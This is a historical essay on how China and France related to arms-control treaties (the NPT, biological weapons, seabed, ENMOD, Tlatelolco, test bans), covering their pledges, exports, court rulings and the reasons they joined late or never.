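Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, comes closer to the Chinese view. He argues that the superpowers used arms control, among other tools, to contain challenges to their dominance, because both feared that such challenges would make war between them more likely. If he is right, China correctly identified what the superpowers were doing but left out much of their motive. They wanted to keep their lead, but they also believed, not absurdly, that more nuclear powers would make the world more dangerous for everybody.

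### The failed conference of 1971

China and France made similar complaints about how the superpowers drafted treaties, but they wanted opposite remedies. France wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate among themselves, as a group of four and later of five, while China wanted every government to take part.

In its statement of 31 July 1963, China proposed that all countries completely ban and destroy nuclear weapons, and that a conference of all heads of government discuss how to do so. Four measures would come first: closing military bases on foreign soil, creating nuclear-free zones in four regions, banning trade in nuclear weapons and their designs, and ending all tests, including underground ones. Zhou Enlai sent the plan to other governments in a letter that Peking Review (1963) printed.

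Taken literally, these first measures would have required the superpowers to clear nuclear weapons from their own territory before discussing disarmament, because the zone for Asia and the Pacific was to include the United States and the Soviet Union. The draft announcement that Wang gave Cabot in Warsaw called for the same zone and for the United States to withdraw all its bases from the areas around China, but no withdrawals by China.

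The Soviet Union's proposal in June 1971 for a conference of the five nuclear powers tested the two remedies. Klein points out that it revived the French idea, which the talks on strategic arms had made more attractive because other states did not want to live under arrangements that two governments had made for themselves. The proposal invited China to negotiate as an equal, four months before it had a seat at the United Nations.

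China turned it down on 30 July. Its government said it would never join nuclear disarmament talks behind the backs of countries without nuclear weapons. Instead, it asked the United States and the Soviet Union to promise not to use nuclear weapons first and to dismantle their nuclear bases in other countries. It also repeated the call for a conference of all states.

The Soviet Union then proposed a world disarmament conference, which the General Assembly debated from 3 November to 16 December 1971. China had been asking for such a conference for eight years but opposed the Soviet version. Qiao complained that it had no clear aim or practical steps and would become a forum for endless talk. According to Klein, the Soviet Union withdrew its text because of this opposition, and 27 countries offered a compromise that called only for consultations. The Assembly adopted the compromise by acclamation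 on the same day it commended the biological convention. The French delegation still preferred separate talks among the nuclear powers, which it considered more efficient, but accepted the idea of a world conference.

China's two refusals are more consistent than they appear, because it wanted the superpowers to act before anyone negotiated. They could pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and withdraw their bases without a conference. Without those steps, a large meeting could have given the superpowers a bigger audience while they went on as before. De Gaulle had expected much the same of the Geneva committee.

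China's conditions suited it well, because it had already pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and had no nuclear bases abroad. They would have required much more of the United States, because NATO's defence plans relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first against larger Soviet armies. China had objected to treaties that required nothing of the states that drafted them and a great deal of other countries, and its own proposal had the same defect. It could reply that the states with thousands of warheads ought to move first, and many governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America agreed.

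China kept making this case at the United Nations through the 1970s, but it gradually stopped treating the two superpowers alike. Hall finds that by the end of 1978 China had singled out the Soviet Union as the main problem in world politics and was moving towards compromise with the United States.

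## Keeping to a treaty without signing it

The Seabed Treaty does not bind France, but as far as anyone knows, France has never put a nuclear weapon on the ocean floor. Its conduct there looks the same as a party's. Governments can observe a treaty they have not signed for quite different reasons, and the differences matter once their interests change.

A government may simply have no wish to do what the treaty bans. This seems to be France's position on the seabed, where it could change its mind without breaking a promise or repealing a law. A government may instead have promised publicly to refrain, as France did with the NPT in 1968, so that it would lose credibility by going back on its word. Or it may have put the ban into its own law, as France did with biological weapons in 1972, so that officials who ignored it would commit a crime and parliament would have to vote to lift it. China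 relied on declarations, and its conduct matched them less closely.

### The pledge of June 1968

On 12 June 1968, in the speech explaining France's abstention on the NPT, Armand Bérard promised that France would behave in future exactly like the states that decided to join. *France Signed the NPT*, a short note in an online archive, quotes an English version of the speech which adds that there should be "no doubt in anyone's mind on that score". A month later the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded that the nuclear powers had noted the promise with satisfaction. The Wilson Center's summary of that record traces the promise to recommendations by Francis Perrin, the scientific head of the French atomic energy commission (CEA).

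The NPT requires less of nuclear-weapon states, such as Britain, than of other states, such as Sweden, and France's promise to keep to the treaty meant meeting the obligations of a nuclear-weapon state. France would have to negotiate on disarmament, not transfer its nuclear weapons to anyone, and give non-nuclear states no help in making their own. It could sell them nuclear material and specialised equipment only under safeguards, meaning inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

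France gave up nothing by keeping its nuclear weapons to itself. Klein quotes Couve de Murville telling the Assembly in 1965 that states with the "formidable privilege" of atomic weapons would never agree to share it. The rule on exports was harder to follow, because the CEA and French industry wanted to sell abroad.

### French nuclear exports in the 1970s

The treaty does not list the equipment it covers. From 1971, a group of exporting states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to draw up a list, which they agreed on by 1972. France did not take part because it was outside the treaty (Sarkar, 2019, *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*). It had promised to act like the members but had no say in what they decided this required.

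French companies' share of nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 per cent in 1965–69 to 18 per cent in 1975–79, according to Sarkar. The most controversial contracts were for reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium can be used in new fuel or in bombs. France agreed to sell one to Pakistan in late 1974, a few months after India's nuclear test, and another to South Korea.

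The Pakistani contract is hard to call a breach of France's pledge to behave "exactly like the states that joined" the NPT. The treaty required no more of an exporter than the kind of safeguards agreement that France, Pakistan and the IAEA signed in March 1976. France was also keeping its pledge if the comparison is with West Germany, which ratified the treaty in May 1975, concluded a huge nuclear deal with Brazil about a month later, and was trying to sell Brazil technology for enriching uranium.

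The French foreign ministry's view of safeguards makes this less reassuring. In November 1974 its secretary general, Geoffroy de Courcel, told an American official that no amount of safeguards could prevent a country from developing nuclear weapons. If he was right, safeguards on a Pakistani reprocessing plant would have achieved little.

The research reactor that France built in Iraq raises a similar difficulty. Akadem, a French Jewish cultural site, dates the cooperation agreement to 18 November 1975 and says it specified peaceful use. Iraq was a party to the NPT, so its own safeguards applied to the sale. Israel did not trust the arrangement, and its aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981. France had also helped Israel's nuclear programme, but mostly before the pledge.

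The French Senate's 1992 report on joining the NPT describes how France tightened its export rules. In May 1975 the prime minister set up a group to examine sensitive exports. In September 1976, after projected sales to South Africa and Pakistan had attracted attention abroad, the government added a council of ministers under the president. That October France promised not to encourage proliferation through commercial competition. In December it stopped authorising new sales of reprocessing plants, although a press report of the time, *French nuclear decision*, said that the plant already sold to Pakistan would apparently go ahead.

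The 1968 pledge seems to have had little to do with this. In Sarkar's account, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted better relations with Washington, while the CEA and his Gaullist prime minister, Jacques Chirac, wanted the contracts. Giscard would not cancel sales himself, but he let the Americans press the buyers to cancel, so France avoided paying compensation or seeming to give in. South Korea dropped its contract in January 1976. In May of that year, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, advised President Ford to let France buy an advanced American computer for its nuclear weapons programme, partly because he hoped France would help with export controls.

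The Pakistani contract lasted until 1978, when France proposed a design that would not yield pure plutonium and Pakistan refused it. Global Chance, a French association critical of nuclear power, credits an American veto rather than French opposition with stopping the plant. That is a little unfair to Giscard, though he probably would not have acted without American pressure.

France also refused for years to demand "full-scope" safeguards, under which a buyer opens all its nuclear plants to inspection, including any it built without help. According to the Sénat, French officials feared that this would push developing countries to trade with each other or with China. France accepted the rule only in 1991, the year it announced it would join the NPT, and thereby stopped new sensitive sales to India, Pakistan, Algeria, Cuba and Israel. The rule went beyond the treaty's text, so the earlier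 refusal did not break the pledge either. On this record France kept its promise as worded, but the wording was too vague to settle any of the disputed cases.

### The biological weapons law

France dealt with biological weapons more precisely. Its cabinet agreed to ban them at home in September 1971, three months before France abstained on the Biological Weapons Convention. The deputy Hébert, reporting for the National Assembly's defence committee, explained why France preferred a law of its own. Klein summarises his four objections to the convention:

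1. It barely touched chemical weapons, although states held very large stocks of them.
2. It had no effective international control over the making, storing and sale of the weapons.
3. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto action on a complaint.
4. A disarmament treaty without verification was a regrettable precedent.

Hébert weakened the second objection himself by conceding that control might matter relatively little for biological weapons, because it was so difficult. He said that it mattered a great deal for chemical weapons, whose factories are hard to hide. His argument supports strict control in a chemical treaty but gives little reason to refuse a biological one.

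The Assembly passed the bill unanimously, and it became the law of 9 June 1972. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi interdisant la mise au point, la fabrication, la détention* (1972), bans anyone from developing, making, holding, acquiring or transferring biological agents and toxins in types and quantities not meant for peaceful or protective purposes. It also bans helping any state, company or person to do so. Offenders face one to five years in prison, a fine of 5,000 to 500,000 francs, or both. Authorised officials may enter the establishments concerned at any time, demand documents and take samples.

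In some ways the French law was stricter than the convention, which tells each party to take the necessary measures at home but does not specify penalties or set a deadline. The junior defence minister told the Senate that ratifying the convention would add nothing and would even weaken the French position, because France was accepting obligations that the convention would not impose. He had a point about the penalties, but the law was narrower in scope. Its main article names agents and toxins, while the convention also covers the equipment and delivery systems for using them.

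Boin (1972), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, answered Hébert for the Senate's foreign affairs and defence committee. He noted that the convention, which France criticised for not banning chemical weapons, at least committed its parties to negotiate a ban, whereas the French bill did not mention them. France also kept chemical weapons, and a later Senate report put the stock at a few thousand tonnes.

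Any party could ask the Security Council for an investigation, and every party had to cooperate with it. Boin thought this was more than the beginnings of international control. He doubted that a permanent member could veto an inquiry without looking like an accomplice. He thought France should have taken part in the talks and proposed that the five permanent members give up their veto in such cases. He accepted that the weak verification was regrettable, but did not think it outweighed a promise by some hundred states never to make or keep these weapons.

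Boin's best argument against staying out of the convention was that the domestic law gave France no right to look into another state's illegal activities, even if they threatened French territory. He overstated this slightly, because France could still raise a threat to peace in the Security Council under the UN Charter. But it could not use the convention's complaints procedure, and the parties had no obligations to it under the convention.

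His committee recommended passing the bill and joining the convention without delay. It was less critical of France's refusal to sign the 1963 test ban. It agreed that France could not have signed while building a nuclear force, but would have preferred a commitment to join once the French tests were over.

The government had a further reason for acting alone. Longequeue (1984), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, observes that a national law let France support biological disarmament without endorsing a product of the Geneva committee. Hébert's four objections did not include this reason. Joining the convention would have meant endorsing the committee's work, however good the verification.

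### China's declarations and its exports

China made no promise like Bérard's when the NPT opened for signature. Its 1963 disarmament plan had included a ban on trade in nuclear weapons, but two years later its foreign minister, Chen Yi, told journalists that it would be better if more countries had atomic bombs. China changed its public position over the following two decades. When Premier Zhao Ziyang visited the White House in January 1984, he said that China did not engage in nuclear proliferation or help other countries develop nuclear weapons. China joined the IAEA the same month.

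China's dealings with Pakistan had been very different. A State Department briefing paper of June 1983 concluded that China had helped Pakistan pursue a nuclear weapons capability, including by helping it to produce fissile material and possibly to design a device. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, later wrote that China had supplied a bomb design and about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1982. The *Washington Post* published his account in 2009. Khan had reasons to spread the blame, and China has denied helping Pakistan to build a bomb. But the weapon designs that Libya, one of Khan's customers, handed over in 2004 included Chinese-language documents, which makes his story more credible.

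If the account is right, China did what the NPT's first article forbids a nuclear-weapon state to do. No French sale of the 1970s came close to that. But China had not joined the treaty, and the transfer Khan described came before Zhao's promise, so Washington could object but could not say that Beijing had violated an obligation.

China also agreed in 1983 to build a research reactor in Algeria, which was also outside the NPT at the time. The reactor became publicly known only in 1991, and Algeria then accepted IAEA safeguards on it. If China had been a party to the treaty, it would have had to insist on safeguards from the start.

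In the mid-1990s, even after China had joined the NPT, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan specialised magnets for enrichment centrifuges at a plant without safeguards. This time the United States could appeal to China's treaty obligations, and in May 1996 Beijing promised not to assist unsafeguarded nuclear facilities. The episode suggests that joining the treaty did more to give other governments a standard to hold China to than to guarantee good conduct.

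### The Latin American protocol

Both governments did sign one nuclear agreement in the early 1970s, Protocol II to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. The 1967 treaty made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The protocol was open to the nuclear powers and committed those that joined to respect the zone, not to contribute to violations, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties.

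France hesitated over the protocol for years, though it had assured Mexico in 1966 that it would not test nuclear weapons in its American departments. Klein lists several problems with the protocol. France might need to move weapons through the zone for its Pacific tests. The treaty let Latin American states define their territory by their own laws, some of which claimed very wide areas of sea, and it allowed no reservations. The protocol would also bind France at once, while Argentina and Brazil, the region's most likely future nuclear powers, were not yet bound. In March 1972 Alfonso García Robles, who had led the negotiation of the treaty, told the Geneva committee that there was nothing "mysterious or esoteric" in the text to justify five years of study.

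France signed on 18 July 1973 and China on 21 August. Mexico's president, Luis Echeverría, had pressed for both signatures in Paris and Beijing that spring. France avoided the ban on reservations by attaching interpretative declarations, one of which preserved its right of self-defence. It probably signed partly to gain goodwill in the region, where its Pacific tests were causing such anger that Peru broke off relations in the week after France signed. But France had always said that it favoured nuclear-weapon-free zones when the countries concerned proposed them.

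The protocol was easier still for China to sign. China had already made a general no-first-use pledge, and in November 1972 it had given Mexico a written promise covering the zone. It was also courting Latin American governments, and it looked more generous than the Soviet Union, which did not sign until 1978. China stated that its signature did not change its opposition to the NPT or the test ban.

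States without nuclear weapons had written the protocol, and it restricted the states that had them, which reversed what both governments disliked about the NPT. This supports their claim that they objected to unequal terms and superpower drafting. The support is fairly weak, because neither planned to attack Latin America, and China in particular was accepting a legal obligation not to do something it had no wish to do.

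### The Nuclear Tests judgments

France had meanwhile acquired another obligation, perhaps without meaning to. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, to stop French atmospheric tests in the Pacific. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and refused to appear. In June the court ordered France to avoid tests that would drop fallout on the two countries while the case went on, but France tested that summer and the next.

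Between June and October 1974 Giscard and his ministers said several times in public that France would move its tests underground once that year's series was over. The court gave judgment on 20 December. It reasoned that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, even if no other state replies or offers anything in return. The court judges that intention from the words and the circumstances, and good faith then requires the state to keep to what it said. The court found that France had intended to be bound by its statements. Australia and New Zealand had therefore got what they wanted, so the court held, by nine votes to six, that it had nothing left to decide.

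An obvious objection to this reasoning is that a government that refuses to come to court because it rejects the court's authority does not seem eager to take on legal duties. Judge de Castro, in dissent, saw no sign that France had meant to create an obligation as binding as a treaty. Four other dissenters argued that the applicants had asked for a ruling that the tests were unlawful, which an assurance about the future did not give them. The majority's conclusion was convenient because it let the court avoid ruling on whether atmospheric tests were legal.

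France did not sign the 1963 test ban, but the Sénat noted in 1992 that France had tested only underground since 1975. France had much the same duty not to test in the atmosphere as a party to the treaty. When it resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its earlier case against France. The court refused because its judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

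Bérard's pledge of 1968 may also have been binding under the court's test, because he spoke publicly for his government about its future conduct. But the court also said it would interpret narrowly any statement in which a state limits its own freedom, and a promise to behave like other states is much harder to apply than a promise to stop exploding bombs above ground. No state ever asked the court to decide whether the pledge was binding, and France withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in January 1974.

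### What an outsider goes without

The most obvious thing missing from this kind of restraint is inspection, but its absence made little difference in France's two main cases. The NPT does not require a nuclear-weapon state to open its own plants, and the biological convention has no inspectors. The French law did provide for inspectors, but they answered to the French state, which other governments would have worried about. A foreign government could check almost nothing in France, and not much more in a country that had joined the convention. Longequeue points out that the parties did not even have to say when they had destroyed their stocks.

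The lack of a duty to consult mattered more. Parties to the biological convention agree to consult each other about any problem, and each may complain to the Security Council about another party. Until France acceded in 1984, it could neither use these procedures nor be subject to them. A government that suspected a French laboratory could ask France about it through ordinary diplomacy, but France had no duty under the convention to answer.

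States outside a treaty also miss the meetings at which parties decide what it means. The first review conference on the biological convention, in March 1980, concluded that the ban covered new scientific techniques, and it discussed whether a party could be sure that others were not diverting permitted agents. France first attended an NPT review conference in 1990, and only as an observer. A state that has promised to act like the members has to choose between following decisions it did not help make and keeping to the treaty as it stood when it made the promise.

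The rules on leaving differ as well. A party may withdraw from the NPT or the biological convention if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the Security Council. The French parliament could have repealed the 1972 law by an ordinary vote without notifying anyone abroad. A public pledge usually has no exit clause. The court said in 1974 that France had not kept an arbitrary power to reconsider its promise about testing, but it did not say what reason would be good enough. On paper, France might therefore have found it harder to withdraw that promise than to leave the test ban treaty, which required three months' notice.

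## Why China and France joined some treaties late and others never

Nobody had amended the treaties that China and France first rejected and later joined, so better terms cannot explain why the two countries joined. When France joined the NPT in 1992, the text was the same one it had called discriminatory in 1968.

### The end of the joint chairmanship

The Geneva committee did change. Klein reported in 1972 that governments were already proposing to end the joint chairmanship and give other members more say over the agenda, partly to reassure France and China in case they decided to join. He was unsure that the superpowers would accept the loss of rank, and equally unsure that France and China would join even a reformed committee, since it would still pursue a kind of disarmament they did not want.

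The General Assembly took up the reform at its first special session on disarmament, from 23 May to 30 June 1978. GAO's *United Nations Special Session on Disarmament* (1979), a report by the US Congress's audit office, records that 149 countries attended, including France and China. The disarmament yearbook of the United Nations (1978) lists a French paper among the drafts that governments submitted to the preparatory committee.

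Under a draft text from the session, circulated by the United Nations (1978), the new committee would decide by consensus, set its own rules and agenda, and rotate the chairmanship among all its members. It would only have to take note of the Assembly's recommendations. The five nuclear powers and 35 other states became members, and the chairmanship passed to a new country every month in alphabetical order.

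France took its seat when the new committee opened in January 1979, and China followed in February 1980. Because the committee decided by consensus, each could veto any text, a power that only the two chairmen had held in practice before 1978.

The reform addressed France's 1971 complaint that two countries ran the committee. France had also complained in 1962 that the committee had too many members, yet the new body had more than twice as many as the one de Gaulle refused to join. France joined anyway, so the committee's size cannot have been a decisive objection.

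The effect on China is harder to isolate. The United States recognised the People's Republic in January 1979, Deng Xiaoping was opening the economy, and China joined the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 1980. A government that was joining these organisations might also have accepted a seat on the old committee if offered one.

### The declarations on joining

When China acceded to the Biological Weapons Convention in November 1984, it attached a statement, which the US State Department reproduces in its list of parties. China approved of the convention's "basic spirit" and recalled that it had been a victim of such weapons, but added that the convention "has its defects". China objected that the convention did not expressly ban the use of biological weapons, lacked "concrete and effective measures for supervision and verification", and had no forceful sanctions in its complaints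 procedure. China also hoped for an early ban on chemical weapons.

Most of this repeats what Hébert said for France in 1972. The point about use was the weakest, because the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which China had accepted, already prohibited it.

China also declared that it had never produced or possessed biological weapons, which the United States disputes. A chronology by NTI (2021), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, quotes a 2010 compliance report by the State Department. The department no longer asserted that China had an offensive programme, but complained that China had never documented the one it "possessed prior to its accession", or shown that it had destroyed it. Neither government has published enough to settle the matter. China had criticised the convention's lack of inspectors, but this also made the convention easy to join, whatever China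 had in its laboratories.

China's statement on the Seabed Treaty in February 1991 was much milder. China only reserved its rights over its territorial sea and the neighbouring waters and seabed, and rejected Taipei's signature. It did not mention verification or complete demilitarisation. Brazil had reserved its coastal rights in almost the same words in 1988, but had added that other states could observe the seabed only in the normal course of navigation. The United States disputed this, as well as Indian and Mexican claims about their continental shelves. The US State Department's *Status of the Seabed Disarmament Treaty* records no American reply to China, which had claimed less.

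China made its most extensive criticisms in its NPT statement of March 1992. The text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Third Supplementary List of Ratifications, Accessions, Withdrawals, Etc. for 1992* (1992).

In the statement, China said that preventing proliferation was "not an end in itself" but a step towards destroying all nuclear weapons. It wanted the countries with the largest arsenals to be the first to halt testing, production and deployment and make drastic cuts. It asked all nuclear powers to renounce first use and bring home any nuclear weapons they kept abroad. Real progress, it said, would then allow a large international conference on nuclear disarmament.

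China had asked for nearly all of this in 1963 and 1971, but this time it joined the treaty without first requiring the others to act. It still wanted them to act before any conference met. It also promised not to advocate or encourage proliferation, reversing Chen Yi's position of 1965.

China did not criticize ENMOD when it acceded on 8 June 2005. Its notification, published in the Macau government's *Aviso do Chefe do Executivo n.º 15/2005* (2005), only applies the convention to Hong Kong and Macau. China did not have to reject a signature by Taipei, because Taipei had lost its UN seat before the convention existed.

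None of these statements contains an accusation of collusion. China had dropped that charge from its treaty papers by 1984, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both still superpowers. It kept its objections to weak verification and unequal nuclear burdens, but raised them only against the treaties that dealt most directly with those subjects. By 2026 it hardly criticised the biological convention, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) credits the treaty with an "irreplaceable role".

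The American and British lists show no French statement attached to either accession, and France gave its reasons at home. In the NPT bill it sent to the French Senate, the government said that France had supported the treaty's aims from the start. It cited France's acceptance in 1978 of guidelines under which exporters demand a promise of peaceful use and international inspection of what they sell. The government was presenting accession as the continuation of an old policy. That may be fair, but it doesn't explain why a country that had always supported the treaty's aims took 24 years to join.

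*France and disarmament from one century to another*, an essay on the French geopolitics site Diploweb, similarly maintains that France has always been a major player in disarmament, and mentions its plans of 1978 and 1991. France's many proposals make this a reasonable description, but it is also a generous one, because France left its seat in Geneva empty for almost 17 years.

### Five explanations and their predictions

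Two American scholars have written the main studies of how China's policy changed. Alastair Iain Johnston argues in *Social States* (2008) that taking part in security institutions made Chinese diplomats more cooperative. Some were persuaded, some copied the institutions' practices, and the government came to care about other members' praise and disapproval. Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), gives much more weight to the United States, which used sanctions and the promise of nuclear technology trade to get China to tighten its export policy between 1980 and 2004.

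The two accounts are compatible, but they predict different dates, as do three other explanations.

| Explanation | Why a government would join | When it should join |
|---|---|---|
| A reformed forum | It has a seat and a veto, so joining no longer endorses superpower control | In the early 1980s for old treaties, at once for new ones |
| A completed weapons programme | The treaty no longer prevents anything it needs to do | Soon after the last test or deployment the treaty would have banned |
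| Reputation and learning | Its diplomats change their views, or it dislikes being isolated | Gradually, after years of membership, and sometimes at a real cost |
| Outside pressure and bargains | Another government threatens it or offers something | When someone cares enough to press, and late or never otherwise |
| The end of the Cold War | A joint superpower order no longer exists to resist | In a burst after 1989 |

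### The accessions of 1983 and 1984

Reform of the negotiating forum better explains the first accessions. The end of the Cold War cannot explain them, because they came in 1983, one of its tensest years. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's list shows that China had signed a convention restricting certain conventional weapons, such as mines and incendiaries, in September 1981 and ratified it the following April. A UN conference open to all states wrote that convention. China then joined the Antarctic Treaty in June 1983 and the Outer Space Treaty in December.

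But China signed the Latin American protocol in 1973, five years before the reform, so it did not need a new committee to accept a treaty it liked.

The reform removed one obstacle for France by replacing the committee whose work France had refused to endorse. The new committee was also negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, with France and China both present, which made the separate treatment of biological weapons less objectionable. France still waited more than five years to join, so the reform probably made accession possible but not urgent.

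France and China joined the biological convention so close together that their accessions look coordinated, but no document cited here shows that they were. By then, the two countries had similar reasons to join.

Outside pressure explains other Chinese decisions of these years better than it explains China's decisions on the treaties. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in January 1984 while it was seeking American nuclear technology, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in July 1985. Medeiros describes this kind of bargain. There is no comparable sign that anyone offered China something for joining the Outer Space Treaty.

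A more mundane possible explanation for several of the Chinese dates is that China tended to join the treaty covering a place at about the time it became active there. It put its first communications satellite into high orbit in April 1984, four months after joining the Outer Space Treaty, and opened its first Antarctic station in February 1985. A Chinese organisation registered a claim to explore for deep-sea minerals in March 1991, within days of China's accession to the Seabed Treaty. China may have wanted a say in the rules, or its officials may have been reading the relevant treaties. The pattern doesn't hold for France, which registered a seabed claim in 1987 but did not join the Seabed Treaty.

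### The NPT accessions of 1992

By 1991 several of these explanations favored France joining the NPT. Mitterrand announced on 3 June that it would, as part of a wider disarmament plan that the United Nations circulated the same day (*Désarmement général et complet*, 1991). The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the old French theory had lost much of its meaning as the Cold War declined, and that Mitterrand wanted a part in shaping the new order. It quoted Claire Tréan of *Le Monde*, who wrote that joining would "put no new constraint on France" but should make its language on disarmament more credible.

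Tréan's remark counts against the idea that France joined because its weapons programme was complete. The NPT would not have constrained the French arsenal in 1968 either. France also announced that it would join ten months before it suspended nuclear tests, and it tested again three years after joining.

The end of the Cold War therefore explains fairly well why France joined when it did, and its immediate motive was reputation. France could hardly keep objecting to "dual control" by two superpowers when one of them was collapsing. The discovery after the Gulf War that Iraq had secretly been pursuing a bomb also made non-proliferation more urgent, which was awkward for France because it had built Iraq's reactor.

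France's decision to join would leave China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. On 10 August 1991, about two months after Mitterrand's announcement, Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided in principle to join.

Either fear of isolation or outside pressure could explain this sequence. China was trying to recover from the sanctions that followed the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Japan was an important source of loans, and the United States was complaining about the reactor in Algeria and Chinese missile sales. The dates alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because a government that wants to restore its reputation is also easier to pressure.

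The less prominent entries on the Foreign Ministry's list give some support to the explanation that China learned inside institutions. China signed the protocols to the South Pacific nuclear-free-zone treaty in February 1987, agreed in 1988 to international safeguards on some of its own civil plants, and joined a convention on protecting nuclear material in February 1989. Taken together with the six treaties, these agreements look more like a steady expansion of China's commitments that began soon after it reached Geneva than like three bursts of accession. The end of the Cold War may have hastened China's decision to join the NPT, but China was already moving in that direction.

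### Why ENMOD took China 14 more years

China did not join ENMOD until June 2005, though it could have done so in 1991 or 1992, when it joined the treaties on the seabed and non-proliferation. Environmental warfare was topical then because Iraq had just set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and the parties to ENMOD held a review conference in 1992.

No Chinese statement explains why China joined ENMOD only in 2005. The treaty seems unlikely to have conflicted with its weapons programme, as there is no evidence that China was preparing for environmental warfare. China runs a very large cloud-seeding programme to bring rain and prevent hail, but ENMOD expressly protects peaceful uses. The Geneva committee had been reformed 27 years earlier and the Cold War had been over for well over a decade, so neither explains the timing.

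The most likely explanation is that no government considered joining ENMOD urgent. Non-members of the NPT faced complaints about their exports and a 1995 conference that would decide the treaty's future. ENMOD, by contrast, had no inspectorate and no regular meetings after 1992, and no other government is known to have pressed China to join. The pressure explanation would predict this for an unimportant treaty.

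The timing of China's accession to ENMOD suggests, but only weakly, that it was routine administration rather than a change of policy. On the same day, China deposited its approval of the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on genetically modified organisms, according to a list from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (2005). Officials may have been clearing a batch of environmental papers. Less than three months later, China published a white paper on arms control, reproduced by China Daily (2005), that lists the new accession in its annex. Joining one more treaty would have improved that annex with almost no downside.

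### Why France joined the NPT but not the Seabed Treaty

France had objected to the unequal terms of both treaties, if anything more strongly to those of the NPT, but it joined the NPT because membership had become valuable. According to the US State Department's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992), the treaty had more than 150 parties by August 1992, and they were due to decide at a conference in 1995 whether to extend it indefinitely. France could attend as a full member only if it joined. The treaty also recognised France as one of five legitimate nuclear powers, and France had already accepted the strictest export rule that its partners wanted.

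The Seabed Treaty offered nothing similar. It gave France no special status, its review conferences decided little, and few governments noticed which states had not joined. Joining would also have reopened the question of what France might do in shallow waters off its coasts. The Académie de marine feared that other states would read accession as a change in nuclear doctrine. The same fear could have applied to the NPT in 1991, but the government evidently thought the benefits of joining that treaty outweighed the risk.

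France's choice to stay out of the Seabed Treaty and ENMOD fits poorly with the theory of learning inside institutions. By 1992 France had sat in the reformed committee for 13 years and was about to help negotiate a test ban, but it still did not join either treaty. Concern for reputation seems to move governments when others are watching a particular treaty, and nobody has been watching whether France joins these two.

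### The test bans of 1963 and 1996

France stopped testing in the atmosphere after 1974, and China exploded its last atmospheric device in October 1980. Neither has ever joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, although each could have done so after those dates without giving up anything it was still doing. Completing its atmospheric testing was therefore not enough to make either country join.

China and France never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Joining would have put them at risk of violating its rule on debris from underground tests, and France had little to gain after the International Court of Justice held it to its promise to stop atmospheric testing. Pride may also have mattered. Both governments had denounced this treaty more loudly than any other, and joining would have looked like admitting they had been wrong.

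The superpowers first tried to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests without France and China. President Carter began talks with the Soviet Union and Britain in 1977, but they failed, according to the French atomic energy commission (CEA, 2026). A new opportunity came when the Soviet Union suspended its tests in October 1991. France followed on 8 April 1992, when Prime Minister Pierre Bérégovoy told parliament that President Mitterrand had suspended testing in the Pacific. CEA's *Les premières décisions françaises* (2026) attributes the French suspension to the new strategic situation, diplomacy and domestic politics. The mention of domestic politics may refer to the recent regional elections, in which ecologist parties had won about a seventh of the vote.

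In July 1993 Mitterrand and President Clinton agreed in Tokyo to work together for a comprehensive test ban. The CEA's *La signature du TICE par la France* (2026) explains that France felt a special responsibility as a nuclear power within the NPT and wanted to take major, irreversible disarmament measures. The CEA designed and tested France's bombs, so it is not a neutral source, and its account simplifies events. Mitterrand's successor, Jacques Chirac, resumed testing in September 1995. *Communication de M. Michel Rocard sur le désarmement nucléaire et la non-prolifération* (1996) records that France completed a series of six explosions before announcing a permanent end to testing.

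The test-ban negotiations began in January 1994 in the reformed Geneva body, by then called the Conference on Disarmament. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican diplomat who had attacked ENMOD in 1976, chaired them in the first year. China, which tested throughout the talks, wanted an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions but gave it up in June 1996 in return for a clause allowing the parties to reconsider the question after ten years. China also made inspections harder to order, as they require 30 votes in the 51-member executive council rather than a simple majority of 26.

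China carried out its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature. France signed on the same day, eight months after its own last test. Both governments kept testing during the negotiations and signed after they had finished. This is the best evidence in the record that completing a weapons programme influenced when they joined treaties.

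This explanation does not fully account for China's decision to sign. China had carried out 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, so a ban froze the kind of lead that China had complained about in 1963. China's generals would presumably have liked more data. Johnston argues that Chinese leaders signed largely because they did not want the world to blame them for wrecking a popular treaty. His argument is persuasive about the signature, since signing put China at a real disadvantage and no one is known to have offered it an adequate reward.

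Taking part in the drafting may also have helped, but comparing 1963 with 1996 cannot show how much. China and France took part the second time, but by then they also had tested weapons, and the Cold War was over. India signed the 1963 treaty at once, though it had no part in drafting it. It then took part in the Geneva negotiations in the 1990s, but blocked consensus on the final text and refused to sign. Being included did not outweigh India's wish to keep the option of testing, which it used in 1998.

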